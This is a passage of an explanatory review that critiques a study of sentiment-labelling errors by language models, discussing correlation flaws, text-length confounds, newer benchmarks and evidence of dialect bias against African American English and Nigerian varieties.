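In both collections, Llama and GPT-4 Turbo made more positive errors and fewer negative ones as the share of family words rose. The results for religion were less consistent. As the share of religious words rose, Gemma made fewer negative errors on Reddit comments (−0.58) but more on tweets (0.34), and Chen and colleagues concede that something other than these words may be responsible. The paper's title refers to words for work, which were associated with negative errors in DeepSeek (0.77).

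None of the 24 categories covers race, age, disability or sexual orientation. Each category also combines many words, so a result for religion doesn't show how a model treats the word "Muslim".

### Problems with the correlations

Correlating the bins' error rates instead of the individual results makes a weak relationship look strong. In an invented example, four bins contain 100 texts each, with family shares of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. A model wrongly labels 60, 64, 68 and 72 of these texts positive. The bins' error rates lie on a straight line, so the method of Chen and colleagues gives a correlation of 1.0. Scoring each text as 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it didn't gives a correlation of 0.09, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

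The significance tests are flawed in a related way because they count every text as separate evidence, even though all the texts in a bin share one error rate. With ten bins of equal size, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.3, which Chen and colleagues call moderate, about 40% of the time. Correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 are much less likely to arise by chance, but something other than the words could still cause them.

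These correlations could come from the length of the texts. One word for a man makes up 10% of a ten-word comment but only 4% of a 25-word comment. Most short texts probably contain only one or two words from a category, so a high share often means that the text is short. This could explain why, on Reddit, each model's errors changed in the same direction with words for men, friends and rewards, which have little in common. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the correlation with positive errors and the second is the correlation with negative errors.

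| Model | Male | Friend | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.62, −0.51 | 0.66, −0.71 | 0.73, −0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.66, −0.68 | 0.79, −0.77 | 0.79, −0.76 |
| Llama | 0.46, −0.55 | 0.61, −0.60 | 0.71, −0.69 |
| DeepSeek | −0.50, 0.70 | −0.55, 0.62 | −0.58, 0.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.45, −0.78 | 0.70, −0.82 | 0.83, −0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55, −0.47 | 0.69, −0.59 | 0.76, −0.61 |

Chen and colleagues did not control for comment length. If DeepSeek tends to classify short neutral comments as negative and the other models tend to classify them as positive, these correlations would appear even if the words had no effect. They acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation, but they conclude that the errors more likely come from biases in the models than from the labels or instructions.

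### The "courageous" headline

Chen and colleagues' example of a human-quality word is "courageous", in a post that links to a report headlined "Millions Of Courageous Americans Overcoming Media Pressure To Be Thin". ChatGPT-3.5 labelled the post positive, with the explanation that the text portrays Americans as courageous. They count this as an error caused by the word.

The example is weak because "neutral" is a doubtful label for the headline, which reads like satire. Someone who takes it literally could reasonably call it positive, and someone who recognizes the satire might call it mocking. If the model made a mistake, it missed the irony, which is a different fault from having a fixed association with one word.

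The model's explanation also does not show that "courageous" decided the label, since "overcoming" could have had the same effect. Replacing "courageous" with "ordinary" would help test this. If the label stayed positive, "courageous" could not be the sole cause.

### Newer models

The language models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues ran the three small ones in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy.

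Later tests confirm that some models underuse the neutral label. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* reports that Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of neutral Turkish texts positive. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026), the models shared 68 errors, 44 of them on neutral texts. Most of the models labelled "I know many developers would like to have this" positive, perhaps because of the word "like".

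Other models have the opposite tendency. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) used the same collection of Reddit comments as Chen and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini chose "neutral" 12 percentage points less often than people did, but Qwen3-8B chose it 16 points more often.

The best recent results are for Nepali. In *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models reached average F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.90 across three labels, about as good as models trained on the data. An average of 0.88 requires at least about 0.65 on neutral, even if the scores on the other two labels are perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.54 on neutral tweets in a smaller test by Chen and colleagues. The *NEPSEE* prompt repeated the human annotators' guidelines, which told the models what "neutral" meant. This may explain part of the improvement, and the different language and texts may also have contributed.

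None of these tests varied identity terms. A search in December 2026 found no published test that puts different identity terms into neutral sentences and compares the sentiment labels from current language models. Kardkovács and colleagues (2025) tested small language models, mostly on sentences that expressed clear feelings. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) describes larger-scale work, but it varies the names of particular entities instead of words for groups.

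The closest match is the hate-speech test by Wang and Song. Changing only the group named in a hateful sentence changed the label for 10.5% of the sentence patterns with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the same test set, so a high overall score doesn't rule out an effect of the identity term. But hateful sentences are far from neutral, and these figures can't be applied to sentiment labels.

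A suitable test would have to separate the effect of an identity term from a general tendency to avoid the label "neutral". In a hypothetical example, a model mislabels 30% of neutral sentences about a "tall" neighbour and 38% of the same sentences when "deaf" replaces "tall". Only the eight-point difference would come from swapping the words. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report combine the two effects.

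### Dialect without an identity term

A classifier can also react to how somebody writes. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* compares "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you", a spelling that reflects African American English. Neither sentence names a group. The score from Flair, a trained sentiment classifier, fell only from 0.996 to 0.911, but Detoxify's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.76. VADER and TextBlob scored both versions 0.

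A broader test in 2024 used a dictionary of African American expressions with more than 1,800 entries. It paired sentences that a language model rated as similar in meaning but that one of six sentiment or toxicity tools scored very differently. Among 243 such pairs from interviews, the more negative or toxic sentence contained more of the expressions in 187 cases and fewer in 30. Among 568 pairs from YouTube film reviews, it contained more in 272 cases and fewer in 209.

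These counts are weak evidence about dialect, because the dictionary evidently matches many ordinary words. The interviews with white speakers from Ohio contained more matches on average (480) than those with African American speakers (434). Longer sentences also have more chances to contain a match. The results also varied by tool. After Andrade and colleagues controlled for other features of the language, the number of expressions had no significant effect on Flair's scores for tweets, but a higher number lowered its scores for the interviews.

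In *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 tweets from African American English into Standard American English, then had four models label the sentiment of both versions. The two labels differed for 21% of the tweets with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, 22% with Phi-3-medium and 28% with Claude 3 Haiku. Claude labeled 198 tweets negative in the original and positive in translation, and apparently only 35 changed the other way.

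Some of those changes may be correct, because the translations also softened the tone. One tweet tells people not to be "such a bitch" about things, and the translation tells them not to be "so difficult". When Hassan and colleagues had the standard versions translated back into African American English, Llama labelled 742 tweets negative after labelling the originals neutral. In the standard versions, it had labelled only 94 of the neutral originals negative. Llama may have reacted to the dialect, or GPT-4o-mini may have exaggerated the dialect when translating.

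The newest evidence comes from Dalhousie University in Canada. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten language models 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, and asked about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how likely each model was to continue with adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady", and compared the result with that for Standard American English:

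| Variety | Negative adjectives | Positive adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 17% more likely | 11% less likely |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 13% more likely | 7% to 10% more likely, depending on the role |
| Nigerian Standard English | 15% less likely | 5% more likely |

The result for African American English is the clearest, because the probabilities of the two kinds of adjective moved in opposite directions. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both kinds, including opposites such as "loud" and "quiet". Much of its effect may therefore not be a judgement of the writer.

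In Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the four versions mean the same thing. But in the study's control test, trivial changes such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue" also shifted the probabilities, and the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

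Abdullah and Orji suggest that unfamiliarity could play a part. The harder a variety was for the models to predict, the more strongly they tended to link it to negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But that correlation is based on only four averages, and chance would produce one at least as strong about 8% of the time. The study also measured adjectives rather than sentiment labels, so it supports the concern about sentiment classifiers only indirectly.

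No list of identity terms can show how a model responds to "Cant fuhgit you", because the sentence contains none of them and so is not counted in any word's profile. Adding dialect words to the list would catch some cases, but not differences in grammar or spelling.

Dialect can also distort the profiles of words that are on the list. Suppose a classifier labels sentences in African American English negative 10 percentage points more often than equivalent sentences in standard English. If 40% of the sentences with "Black" are in that dialect, compared with 10% of the whole collection, the profile of "Black" will be 3 points more negative than the base rate for that reason alone. Swapping "Black" for another word would not reveal the cause, since the dialect stays the same. Human labels could reveal it, but only if the labellers understand the dialect well enough to avoid the same mistakes.
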